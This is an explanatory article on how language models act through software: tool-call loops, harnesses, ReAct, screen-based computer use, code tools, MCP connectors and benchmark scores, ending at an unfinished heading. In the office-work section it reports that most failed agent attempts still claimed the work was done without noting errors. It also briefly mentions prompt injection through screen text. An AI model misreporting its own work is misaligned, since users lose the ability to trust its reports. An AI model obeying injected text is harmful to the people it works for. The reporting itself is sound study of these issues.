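# How language models use software: web browsers, spreadsheets and design tools

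## How a language model acts through software

A large language model is a program that continues text, trained on a very large body of writing. It answers a question one *token* at a time; a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Many models also accept images as input. Since the early 2020s developers have connected such models to other software so that they can look up a web page, run a calculation, correct a spreadsheet or change a drawing. A *tool* is a program outside the model that can be run when the model requests it. An *agent* is a model that uses tools repeatedly until it signals that its task is finished.

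When a language model uses software, the model itself only writes text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The researcher Nathan Lambert gives two examples of this limit in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*. If someone asks a model who the president is today, its answer may be out of date because its knowledge ends where its training text ends, although one web search would settle the matter. If someone asks it to move the research papers in a downloads folder to another folder and put each paper's date in its file name, the model can explain how, but it can't move or rename the files just by writing text.

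An ordinary program called the *harness* connects the model to everything else. According to Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?*, it reads the model's text, recognises commands, executes them and feeds the output back to the model. It also checks whether the agent has permission for what it has requested. Lambert now counts the harness as part of what people mean by a language model, together with the tools and the trained network itself. He cites a result from the chipmaker NVIDIA on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software. The same model scored 3.8 inside OpenAI's Codex harness and 34.6 inside another harness, Qwen Code. Further training inside the Codex harness raised the first score to 26.4, while similar training inside Qwen Code barely changed the second. An agent's test score therefore depends on both the model and the harness.

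### The loop, step by step

Before the user types anything, a developer writes a description of each tool, with its name, a sentence or two on what it is for, and a list of the inputs it needs. The example in OpenAI's *Function calling* is a tool named get_weather with one input, a location. The harness puts these descriptions into the text that the model reads, alongside the user's request. They count towards the limit on how much text the model can read at once (its *context window*) and add to the bill, and OpenAI suggests offering fewer than twenty tools at the start of a turn. The model has to work out how to use a tool from its description alone, because it never receives the code behind the tool.

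When the user asks about the weather in Paris, the model writes a *tool call* instead of an answer. The call contains the tool's name, get_weather, and the input "Paris", in a fixed format that a program can read. Developers train models to do this. According to Lambert's chapter *Tool Use and Function Calling*, the training covers when to make a call, how to fill in the inputs and how to use the result.

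The harness detects the call, runs the weather lookup and receives a reading of 25 degrees Celsius, called the *tool result*. It adds the result to the conversation, tagged with the identifier of the call it answers, and sends the whole conversation to the model again. The model continues from this single text, which now contains the question, the call and the result. It may write the answer or another call. If it writes another call, the harness repeats these steps.

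The loop usually ends when the model writes a message that contains no tool call. That message may be an answer or a question to the user. Anthropic lists other reasons for stopping, including a length limit and a refusal, and leaves the developer's program to handle them. Lambert writes the core of the loop in about a dozen lines of code. The basic loop checks only whether the latest response contains a tool call, not whether the task succeeded.

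Long tasks strain this design because the conversation keeps growing. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sends the full history with every request. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth request carries about 100,000 tokens, and the hundred requests together carry about five million. Codex avoids much of the repeated computation by reusing earlier work on the unchanged opening of the text. This saves money but frees no space in the context window, so once the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, in which the agent's earlier results may be condensed.

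### Reasoning between actions

Agents usually reason in words between calls, a practice that owes much to work at Princeton and Google. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) observed that researchers had mostly studied step-by-step reasoning in words separately from choosing actions. The team had a model do both in one running text. The model writes a thought, then an action, reads an observation (whatever the environment returned), and thinks again.

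In their notation, the context at step t is the list of everything so far,

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where each o is an observation and each a an action. ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A thought is an action taken from L. It has no effect on the outside world and brings back no observation. Its only effect is to lengthen the context from which the next step starts, and that can be enough to keep a plan on course.

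For factual questions, the model could take three actions: search for a Wikipedia entry, look up a phrase within it, and finish with an answer. On Fever, a test of whether Wikipedia supports a given claim, Google's PaLM-540B model was right 60.9% of the time with ReAct, which combines reasoning and actions, 58.9% with actions alone and 56.3% with reasoning alone. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on two or more passages, reasoning alone did slightly better than ReAct, 29.4% to 27.4%. Yao and colleagues read 200 of the HotpotQA transcripts to find out why. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none of the failures with ReAct. Nearly half of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including repeating the same step, and another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful.

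The gain was larger on interactive tasks. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, the best ReAct run completed 71% of tasks, compared with 45% for the best run without thoughts. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, ReAct completed 40% of tasks, compared with 30% without thoughts and about 60% for human experts.

Yao and colleagues say the first closed loop of this kind they know of was Inner Monologue, an earlier robotics system. Researchers disagree about why ReAct improved results. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its success on tasks such as ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the task and the worked examples in the prompt, and reports that small changes to those examples, such as using synonyms, disrupt the results. This is a serious objection to the original explanation but a weaker one to the design,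 because ReAct's main experiments relied on a handful of examples to convey the format, whereas developers now train models on tool use directly. Lambert writes that every modern agent still interleaves reasoning and tool calls.

### Three routes into an application

The loop is the same whatever the tool does. What varies is how a call reaches the application where the work is.

In the first route, called *computer use*, the model operates software through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, much as a person would. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* gives Claude seventeen tools for this, including tools to capture the screen, click at a point, type a string, press a key and zoom in on small text. The model specifies a point by its pixel coordinates, measured from the top left corner of the screenshot. The harness carries out each action on a virtual desktop and returns a screenshot when the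 model requests one.

With *code tools*, the model writes a short program and the harness runs it, normally in an isolated environment. Whatever the program prints becomes the tool result. The program does not have to open the application. For example, the Python library openpyxl can read and write Excel workbook files on a machine without Excel.

A *connector* exposes an application's functions to the model as named tools. Google's *MCP Reference* lists the tools in its Google Sheets connector, including get_values to read cells, update_values to write values and update_formulas to write formulas. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, and Google's server makes the edit. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, an open standard for describing and calling tools that lets one connector work with many models.

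Developers can combine the routes. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* describes a single loop that includes screen control, code execution and a browser tool that supplies a screenshot and the underlying structure of the page. With OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the model writes a program that can call other tools, including those from a connector.

### One correction made three ways

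Suppose an office keeps a sheet named Supplies. Cells B2 to B5 hold the costs of paper (40), pens (15), toner (120) and envelopes (25). Cell B6 should show the total, 200, but it shows 175 because its formula, =SUM(B2:B4), leaves out B5. An employee asks an agent to correct the total.

When the agent works by screen, it first takes a screenshot, which shows the sheet with 175 at the bottom. It clicks on that cell, takes another screenshot, and finds the faulty formula in the bar above the grid. It then sends four calls together: click the cell at (412, 318), for example; type =SUM(B2:B5); press Return; take a screenshot. Under Anthropic's scheme, the harness only has to return "OK" for each of the first three calls and an image for the last. The image shows 200 in B6. The "OK" after the typing confirms only that the keystrokes were sent. If the click had landed one row too high, the model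 would have received the same "OK", even though the formula had overwritten the price of the envelopes in B5.

**By code.** The agent writes a few lines of Python:

```python
from openpyxl import load_workbook

wb = load_workbook("supplies.xlsx")
ws = wb["Supplies"]
ws["B6"] = "=SUM(B2:B5)"
wb.save("supplies.xlsx")
print(ws["B6"].value)
```

The tool result is the text `=SUM(B2:B5)`, not the number 200. Without the program's last line, the model would have received nothing back. A spreadsheet application stores both a formula and its calculated result, but a script that reads the cell in the ordinary way gets the formula, as tuxpool's *openpyxl* (2025) warns other programmers. Here the script has no fresh result to read, since the library never evaluates formulas, according to openpyxl's *Simple Formualae*. The total will exist once a spreadsheet application opens the file and recalculates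 it. Until then, the model has only the formula it wrote and must work out for itself what the cell will show.

Through a connector, the agent calls update_formulas with the spreadsheet's ID, the range Supplies!B6 and the formula =SUM(B2:B5). The reply gives the range and the number of rows, columns and cells updated, which is one of each. According to Google's reference for this type of reply, the new contents are included only if they are requested, and update_formulas lists no input for requesting them. To see the formula's result, 200, the agent must make a second call, get_values, on the same cell.

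An agent could also make a less visible mistake through the connector by calling update_values with the plain number 200. The sheet would look right, and the reply would show one updated cell, as before. But B6 would contain a *hard-coded value*, a number typed in where a formula should calculate it. If the price of toner then rose to 130, the total would stay at 200.

### What the connection adds

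A connection to software gives a model three things that it lacks alone, and they carry different risks.

A search tool or a database can give a model facts that are newer than its training text or were never in it, such as the contents of this office's supplies sheet. Tools also make exact calculation possible. A model generates its answer token by token according to probabilities, and even a capable one can make mistakes in a long sum. If it writes a short program instead, the computer does the arithmetic. Lambert's example is the fiftieth Fibonacci number, 12,586,269,025, which a loop of a few lines can compute without the model having to recall it. But the computer follows wrong instructions just as exactly, as when the faulty formula in the supplies sheet correctly added its three cells.

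Finally, tools let a language model change things outside the conversation. *Tool Learning with Large Language Models* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of reserving a conference room and booking a flight. A language model cannot do either alone, but it can do both by filling in a tool's inputs. Anthropic refers to such calls as actions with side effects.

When a language model acts through software, its errors can persist after the conversation ends. If a model with no tools gives a wrong total, the mistake stays in the chat, where a reader who doubts it can add the numbers again. If an agent saves that total in a workbook, other formulas may use it, and a colleague who never saw the conversation may order supplies based on it. The agent itself may read the cell a few steps later and treat the figure as correct. Some changes are easy to reverse, particularly where the application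 keeps earlier versions of a file, but someone has to notice the error first. It may be impossible to reverse a sent email or a completed purchase.

Reading a cell twice does no harm, but an agent that adds a row, receives no reply and tries again may leave two rows behind. Connectors can carry labels for such risks. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* marks whether each tool is read-only, destructive or safe to repeat, and a harness can use these labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. However, Google marks update_values as non-destructive even though it replaces the cell's previous contents, and it notes that most client programs treat the labels as untrusted.

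In the ReAct experiments, Yao and colleagues avoided the problem by confining their model to Wikipedia and the simulated shop, with no means of editing articles or making real purchases. Agents that do office work cannot have the same protection, because their work requires them to change files.

### Ground truth and the closing report

When an agent finishes, it normally writes a message to the user, such as Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for". Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the files it has changed on the user's machine. The model writes the message from the text in its context, and the harness passes it on without comparing it with the files.

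*Ground truth* means the facts about a task or its result, established independently of the agent's report. In the supplies example, the agent's final report might be "I have corrected the total to 200." The ground truth includes the formula in B6 of the saved file, the number a spreadsheet application calculates from it, and whether the agent altered any other cell. A person or a separate program can establish these facts by opening the workbook and comparing it with an earlier copy.

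Tool results are better evidence than the model's closing message because they come from outside the model, but each covers only a small part of what happened, such as that the keystrokes were sent, that the file now contains certain text, or that one cell changed. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes its actions have worked without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot and evaluate the outcome after every step. These checks catch errors while there is still time to correct them. If the agent then writes that it checked the screen and found 200, the user still has to look at the screenshot or the workbook to confirm it, because that statement is also part of the agent's own report.

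Some relevant facts lie outside the software. If the toner cost 130 but someone entered 120, the formula can be correct and the workbook can calculate it correctly, but the total will still be 10 less than the 210 the office spent. A person or an agent would have to compare the sheet with the supplier's invoice to find the error.

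## The case for working through the screen

To check the price of toner in the supplies sheet, an agent would need the supplier's invoice, which may be on a website built for human customers. That site may have no connector and no file for a script to open, but it has a screen, as nearly all software does. The case for computer use is that an agent that can work a screen can use any of this software without waiting for someone to build an integration.

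Anthropic was the first to put the idea into practice. Its *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced a public beta of the technique for developers on 22 October. Until then, developers had built special tools and environments to suit the model. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* proposes instead to "make the model fit the tools", so that Claude uses existing programs as a person would.

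OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, a product that carried out tasks on websites. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the screen, mouse and keyboard as a "universal interface". The usual alternative is an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that a program's maker publishes for other programs to use. Many programs have no API, or one that covers only some of their functions. OpenAI's argument is about the "long tail" of digital work, the many tasks that specialised interfaces do not cover. Someone has to build a connector for each application, and few will do so for a program with a few hundred users.

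When a doctor recommends an MRI scan, for example, the information the insurer needs may already be in the patient's record, but staff still have to find it and type it into the insurer's separate website. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) proposes that an agent do this by clicking and typing in the software the staff already use.

Claims about what models can do through the screen have grown as the models have improved. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could do "anything a human can do with a computer without an API" (quoted in Kim, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and the Fourth Exponential*). He also told reporters that Astra worked through spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). *GPT-6，“强拆”App的墙*, an article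 on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, acknowledges that APIs used to be faster, more stable and easier to restrict with permissions, so the screen was a last resort. It argues that Astra can now choose between APIs and the screen, so a missing API no longer prevents an AI from doing the work.

### From a text browser to screenshots

The first well-known browsing agent could not see web pages. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI researchers gave GPT-3, a model that accepted only text, a text-based web browser. At each step the model received a written summary containing the question, its past actions and the part of the page it had reached. It replied with one of ten commands, which included searching with Bing, following a link, finding a phrase, scrolling, and quoting a passage for use in the final answer. A program prepared each page by removing the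 layout, numbering the links and replacing each picture with its written description, or with the word "Image" if it had none.

WebGPT's text-based browser was enough for looking things up. Human judges preferred the best WebGPT model's answers 56% of the time over answers written by people using the same browser. But WebGPT had no commands for filling in forms or pressing buttons, and reducing a page to text loses whatever the page conveyed through position, colour or images.

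Screenshots removed both limits once models could take images as input. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general form of this approach in a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, that runs on real operating systems. The agent receives a picture of the whole desktop and can do anything a mouse and keyboard can do, including dragging, right-clicking and using shortcuts. Earlier web agents had a narrower list of actions, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues thought limited what the agents could learn. Anthropic's beta worked in much the same way. As Willison (2024) pointed out in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, the developer, not Anthropic, provided the computer and sent the model its screenshots.

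### From pixels to a click

To give the coordinates of a click, the model has to locate the right button or cell in the screenshot, which researchers call *grounding*. Anthropic says Claude counts how many pixels the cursor must move across and down, and that training it to count accurately was critical. Models of early 2024 were poor at grounding, and Xie and colleagues list imprecise coordinates among the main causes of failure in their tests. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating items on a screen, Astra scored 92.7%, up from 76.9% for OpenAI's previous best model, according to 华尔街见闻.

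A click can miss even when the model locates a button correctly, because the harness may mishandle the coordinates. Developers shrink large screenshots because they take a lot of computation to process. Suppose the harness reduces a 1,920 by 1,080 screen to a 1,280 by 720 picture. A button at (1500, 900) on the real screen now appears at (1000, 600) in the picture. The model gives the second position, so the harness has to multiply both numbers by 1.5 before it clicks. Otherwise the click lands 500 pixels too far left and 300 too high. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* describes a related problem. The company's servers shrink any image above a certain size, which for the Claude 4.6 models was 1,568 pixels on the longer side or 1.15 million pixels in all. A harness that sends a larger image may treat the model's coordinates as positions in the original when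 they refer to the smaller copy. Shrinking also makes small print harder to read.

Claude is also limited by seeing the screen as a series of still pictures, so it can miss a notification that appears and vanishes between two of them. Anthropic compared this to a flipbook. Claude made other mistakes while the company was recording early demonstrations. In one session it accidentally stopped a long screen recording, and all the footage was lost. In another it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

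Looking at the screen after every action is also slow, because each look requires sending another image and waiting for another response from the model. Developers therefore let a model *batch* its actions, as the agent in the supplies example did when it sent its click, formula and Return key together. But the model then chooses the later actions before it can see what the earlier ones did. If a pop-up window opens after the click, the agent may type the formula into it. Batching suits steps with predictable effects, and a careful agent takes a new screenshot before any step that depends on the last one.

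### What the page's source adds, and where it fails

An agent in a browser can use text as well as pictures. A web page arrives as source code, which contains the page's text and describes its links, buttons and boxes. Operating systems also maintain an *accessibility tree*, a structured list of the items on the screen, for programs such as screen readers for blind people. The list can give each item's type, name, text, position and size, so a model can read a button's position instead of estimating it from the image.

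In early 2024, adding the accessibility tree to screenshots helped some models a great deal. When Xie and colleagues tested GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model of the time, on their 369 tasks, it completed 5.3% from screenshots alone and 12.2% with the tree added. Google's Gemini-Pro-1.5 did not improve, scoring 5.4% without the tree and 5.1% with it. The raw tree could run to millions of tokens, so the team had to filter it heavily, and some programs support it badly or not at all. For these reasons, they argued that using screenshots alone should be the eventual goal, even though it was the weakest method in their results. Later scores have supported their argument.

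An ordinary web page contains its words as text that a program can extract, but Excel for the web draws much of its interface on a *canvas*, an area of the page that a program paints dot by dot. The page's source includes the canvas but not the values drawn on it, such as the 175 that a person sees in cell B6. An agent that depends on the source therefore cannot read the grid. An agent working from screenshots can, provided that it reads the digits correctly.

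### Training a model to use a screen

A model trained only on text and images has not learned which commands a harness accepts, or that a menu must be open before anyone can choose from it. WebGPT's developers addressed this in two stages, which later work has built on. First, they trained GPT-3 to imitate about 6,000 recorded examples of people answering questions with the text browser. Then they asked people to compare about 21,500 pairs of the model's answers, and trained a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer.

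That prediction served as a score for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Nakano and colleagues found a modest gain, with people preferring the reinforcement-learning model's answers to those of the model trained only on imitation 58% of the time. Generating 64 answers and keeping the one with the highest predicted score did better, at 68%, and needed no further training.

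Work on a desktop allows a more objective score, because a program can inspect the result. Xie and colleagues write the reward as a function

R : S × A → [0, 1],

where S is the set of possible states of the computer and A the set of actions. At the last step the agent receives 1 if the computer is in the state that the task called for, a fraction if it got part of the way, and 0 otherwise. An agent also earns the reward by correctly declaring an impossible task impossible. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to raise its average reward over many attempts.

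This method needs a computer that can return to exactly the same starting point, and a reliable automatic check. OSWorld provides both. Its tasks run in *virtual machines*, which are simulated computers inside a larger machine. A program can restore them from a saved copy, and many can run at once. The checks are slow to write. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours building the tasks, including around two hours per task on the checking program.

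Developers have said less about how they trained their own models. Anthropic reported that it trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, and was surprised at how quickly the skill carried over to other software. OpenAI said that it trained its agent with reinforcement learning but did not describe the tasks or the rewards. The agent's universal interface did not give it equal skill in every program. OpenAI said that it struggled with interfaces it had rarely encountered in training. It completed a formatting task in an unfamiliar web-based text editor in 4 of 10 attempts, but made a shopping list in a to-do application in all 10.

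### OSWorld scores from 2024 to 2026

The first OSWorld is the best record of progress. Its 369 tasks cover web browsing, email, office documents, image editing and other everyday work, and 101 of them involve more than one application. For the human comparison, computer science students who had not used the software before completed 72.4% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds.

Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* explains that in July 2025 OSWorld's maintainers began running models themselves, under consistent settings, on a corrected release called OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* reproduces their results. The agents saw only screenshots, except where the table notes otherwise.

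| Date | Agent | Release | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4, accessibility tree only | Original | 12.2% |
| April 2024 | Gemini-ProV | Original | 5.8% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original | 14.9% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | Original | 38.1% |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's computer-use-preview | Verified | 31.3% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 62.9% |
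| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Verified | 72.1% |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Verified | 83.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Verified | 86.0% |

The two releases are not strictly comparable, as the lower score for OpenAI's agent in July 2025 suggests. Scores also depend on the number of steps allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks within 15 steps, 58.1% within 50 and 62.9% within 100. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps in 2024, so part of the rise since then comes from higher limits. But most of the improvement must be real, since no model in 2024 came near 42.9% within 15 steps. Anthropic's own test reports agree with the maintainers' figures. In a table that R&D World (2026) compiled in June, the company's models score between 83.4% and 85.4%.

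These scores are above the human figure of 72.4%, but the people in that comparison were new to the software. An experienced bookkeeper might well do better in a spreadsheet than a student who has never used one.

### Office work in the browser

The most direct test of the screen route in ordinary office software dates from 8 December 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis set out to build a benchmark but found that the leading models already scored close to the maximum, so it instead reported the results in *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved*.

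The test has 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint for the web. For each one, the agent gets a short brief and some files in a real OneDrive folder. It has 17 tools, 15 of which operate the browser, for example by taking a screenshot, clicking at a point, typing, scrolling or switching tabs. A batch tool runs several browser actions in one call, and a finish tool ends the task. The agent receives no text from inside the document, no accessibility tree and no direct access to the files. Most tasks allow 120 turns, with 50 more if there is a second file to deliver, and none may take longer than two hours.

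After the agent finishes, a *deterministic grader* checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit. The grader is an ordinary program that uses no language model and always gives the same result for the same file. In the firm's example, a sheet lists June spending of 130 on paper, 52 on ink and 18 on tape, and the brief requires the June total in cell C5. The agent clicks on the cell, types 200 and presses Enter. The grader confirms that C5 shows 200 and that the other cells are unchanged. The 200 is a hard-coded value, but it passes because the brief required only a total.

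GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98% at their highest settings, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. Two tasks that require the agent to follow a drawn line account for most of the missing points. On the other 50 tasks, Opus scored 100%, Astra 99.9%, Terra 99.6% and Sol 99.5%. Opus therefore earned only about half the available credit on the two line-following tasks. The firm tried several ways of making the tasks harder, but none produced fair tasks on which the top models differed in their use of the browser.

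Models now have more trouble reading the screen than clicking on it. Artificial Analysis audited the points that seven models lost and found that misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of each model's losses. Five models, including Terra, Opus and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving.

Misreading is troublesome because the agent's own checks can easily miss it. In the June example, suppose an agent reads the 18 for tape as 16. It adds up the column, types 198, and takes a screenshot to confirm the result, which shows 198 in C5 as intended. Checking after each step, as Anthropic recommends, would catch a click in the wrong cell, but it would catch this mistake only if the agent looked again at the source figures and read them differently.

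The closing reports reflect this. The instructions told each agent to finish once it believed the work was complete. Of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 (87%) still reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. Because this figure covers only attempts that lost points, it is not the chance that any given report is false, which must be much lower for the best models on these tasks. But a user who relies on the agent to point out its own mistakes will miss most of them.

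Many of these reports were probably sincere, in the sense that nothing in the agent's context showed an error. Training may also contribute, because a reward such as OSWorld's depends on the state of the computer. On a feasible task, an agent earns no extra reward for adding that it was unsure of a figure. The developers of these models have not disclosed whether they trained them this way.

Running the task again only partly solves the problem. For four models, including Terra and Haiku, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong in every attempt. Someone who compared two runs would see the same wrong number twice and might conclude that it was right.

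### How far "solved" applies

*Computer Using AI is Solved* (Furze, 2026) had used the same word as Artificial Analysis in September, concluding after everyday work with the new models that computer use was mostly solved. Kim, who had found the technique slow and clumsy a year earlier, reported that Astra handled basic financial spreadsheets easily. The December results support this view for browser control. The claim is harder to justify for office work in general, because the tasks behind it are short and have clear briefs.

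The median task in the original OSWorld took a person less than two minutes. Its successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), describes such earlier tests as mostly short and narrow. The median workflow in the new benchmark takes a person about 1.6 hours, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which is roughly fifty times as long. Artificial Analysis's office tasks are also short for the agents, at 1.9 minutes per task for Terra and 7.8 for Opus. The firm calculates these times from how much text each model writes and how fast it writes, rather than measuring elapsed time. The 98% scores do not include the firm's 25 longer banking tasks, which have a median of ten source files per task and allow 350 to 900 turns each.

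A misreading can affect more steps in a longer task. If an agent misreads a figure in the first of ten files, it may use that figure correctly in every later step, and each of those steps will look sound.

The briefs matter just as much. Some of the 52 name the command to use, such as Cut (Ctrl+X), and an automatic grader needs tasks with a definite right answer, which office requests often lack. OpenAI had already seen how much wording could change the outcome in 2025, when it asked its agent to find a London concert hall for 150 people at under £90 an hour. The agent succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts when the prompt gave exact hours and a hint to look in the site's filters, but in only 3 of 10 without the exact end time and the hint. Ten attempts is a small sample and the model is old, but the website and the screen controls were the same both times.

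More recent models still have trouble when they must work out for themselves what a task requires. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* contains 91 tasks from four projects, each lasting several weeks, with thousands of files between them. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that in June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, and it describes the source material as fragments spread over chat messages, emails, meeting transcripts and large data exports. This *strict pass rate* gives no partial credit, so it is a harsher measure than the 98% average, and newer models have appeared since. Better mouse control would not raise the score much, because most of the difficulty lies in finding the relevant facts and deciding what the finished document should contain.

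Working through the screen can also cost more than using code. An attempt at one of the 52 tasks cost $0.17 with Terra and $2.90 with Opus. When Artificial Analysis gave the top models code tools instead of the browser, they scored two to three points higher at a third to half of the cost. The case for the screen is therefore strongest where there is no other way in, as with an insurer's website that offers no API, and much weaker for an Excel workbook that a short script can open. An agent that reads a screen may also wrongly obey text that a stranger has put there, a risk known as *prompt injection* that Anthropic raised when it launched the screen-based technique.

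## The case for working through code and connectors

People who favour code and connectors start from the fact that a screen presents information for human eyes, so a model working from screenshots has to turn pixels back into data. It may misread 18 as 16, even though the computer already stores the correct number. A connector would return the characters 18, and a script could print them.

*Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Microsoft Research, calls the usual design a "human-interaction prior", an assumption that software must be used the way people use it. An agent designed this way may work hard to locate a field by its coordinates even though the application can supply the field's name and value, or drag the cursor through data that a few lines of code could process.

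Much of this work happens on the *command line*, where a person or an agent runs programs by typing commands. Even *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey that argues for screen agents, acknowledges that the command line gives clearer feedback, because a program returns text and a code that signals success or failure. The command line is also quicker, since a task that takes one command may take several actions on the screen, as *ClawGUI* (2026) points out.

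The log is also easier to use. A record of tool calls might show that the agent wrote =SUM(B2:B5) to cell B6 of the Supplies sheet. A record of clicks might show that it clicked at (412, 318), which means little without the screenshot from that moment.

### A function call in full

Developers describe a tool's inputs with a *schema*, a statement of the form that data must take. They usually write it in JSON, a text format for labelled values. A simple tool for correcting the supplies sheet might have this definition:

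```json
{
  "name": "set_formula",
  "description": "Write a formula into one cell.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "sheet": {"type": "string"},
      "cell": {"type": "string", "description": "For example, B6"},
      "formula": {"type": "string", "description": "Starts with ="}
    },
    "required": ["sheet", "cell", "formula"]
  }
}
```

The schema requires three inputs, each a string of characters. To use the tool, the model writes the tool's name and the inputs `{"sheet": "Supplies", "cell": "B6", "formula": "=SUM(B2:B5)"}`. If the model leaves out a bracket or an input, the harness cannot run the call.

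According to Lambert, commercial systems prevent such errors with *constrained decoding*. A model normally gives every possible next token a probability p(t), and the software picks from among them. Under constrained decoding, the software first works out the set V of tokens that could continue a valid call. It then uses the probabilities

q(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), summed over all u in V, if t is in V, and q(t) = 0 otherwise.

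Suppose a tool for reporting faults accepts only the priorities low, medium, high and critical. Once the model has written the label "priority", every token that would lead to any other word, such as "urgent", has a probability of zero. The call will have the right form as long as the model finishes it.

The content can still be wrong. The model could mark a complete breakdown as low priority, or write =SUM(B2:B4), the faulty formula from the supplies sheet, which is as valid a string as the correct one. The constraint can even hide missing information. If the schema requires an invoice number and the user never gave one, a model that has begun the call has to write something in that field.

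Schemas also leave out conventions. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of a due date, which a schema may define only as a string, so the model has to guess between "2024-11-06" and "Nov 6, 2024". Anthropic addresses this by adding a few sample calls to the definition, which raised accuracy on complicated inputs from 72% to 90% in its internal tests.

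### How models learn to choose a tool

Early systems such as WebGPT learned a fixed set of commands from human examples. *How LLMs are trained for function calling*, a history of the methods, describes how Toolformer (2023) removed the need for those examples. Its developers had a language model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept only those whose results made the following words easier to predict. If L₀ is the prediction error without the result and L₁ the error with it, a call stays in the training text when

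L₀ − L₁ ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the developers choose. The call "Calculator(400 / 1400)", for instance, returns 0.29, which makes a following "29%" much easier to predict.

Toolformer could use only five tools. To train a model to use unfamiliar tools, NexusRaven (2023) started from a large collection of code. A language model described each function and wrote requests that would require it. Similar functions were then added as decoys, so that the model being trained had to tell them apart. OpenAI had already set the commercial pattern in June 2023 with models trained to detect when a request needed a function and to reply with JSON that matched the function's signature. It did not explain how it trained them, and many other developers have said little or nothing about their methods.

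Developers now do much of this training through reinforcement learning on whole tasks. Lambert notes that they exclude the tools' outputs from what the model learns to predict, because the model should learn to use a search engine rather than imitate one.

Some models still rarely use the tools they have. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) reports on agents that could choose between the screen and named tools. One model called a tool on fewer than one task in five, and never in the media player VLC, where tools could help with 16 of the 17 tasks. Reinforcement learning improved the model's decisions about when to call a tool but not its skill in using one.

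### MCP step by step

Before there was a common standard, developers had to write a separate link for each pairing of an agent and an application. Five agents and twenty applications could need a hundred links. With a shared standard, developers write one for each agent and one for each application, or twenty-five in all. Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this purpose in November 2024, and its *Code execution with MCP* says developers have since built thousands of MCP servers.

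An MCP *server* is a program that wraps an application's functions as tools. The *host* is the application the user sees, such as Claude or ChatGPT, and the *client* is the part of the host that communicates with servers.

Suppose the office connects its spreadsheet to a chat application. The client sends the server the request `tools/list`, and the server replies with a name, a description and an input schema for each tool. The host puts these in the model's context. When the user asks for the correct total, the model writes a call to set_formula, and the client passes it on:

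```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "set_formula",
            "arguments": {"sheet": "Supplies", "cell": "B6",
                          "formula": "=SUM(B2:B5)"}}}
```

The server checks the request, makes the edit through the spreadsheet's programming interface, and returns a result with the same number, 7, so the client can match it to the call. The loop then continues as with any other tool.

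MCP standardises the messages but not the quality of the tools behind them, and it does not necessarily make a model better at using tools than typed commands would. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) gave six models the same operations through MCP and as typed commands. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, scored 56.7 with typed commands and 20.1 with MCP in ALFWorld, a simulated household. In WebShop, a simulated shop, it scored 59.5 with typed commands and 64.4 with MCP. The better form varied with the model and the task, so a poor score through a connector may reflect how the connector presents its operations.

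### When tool descriptions fill the context

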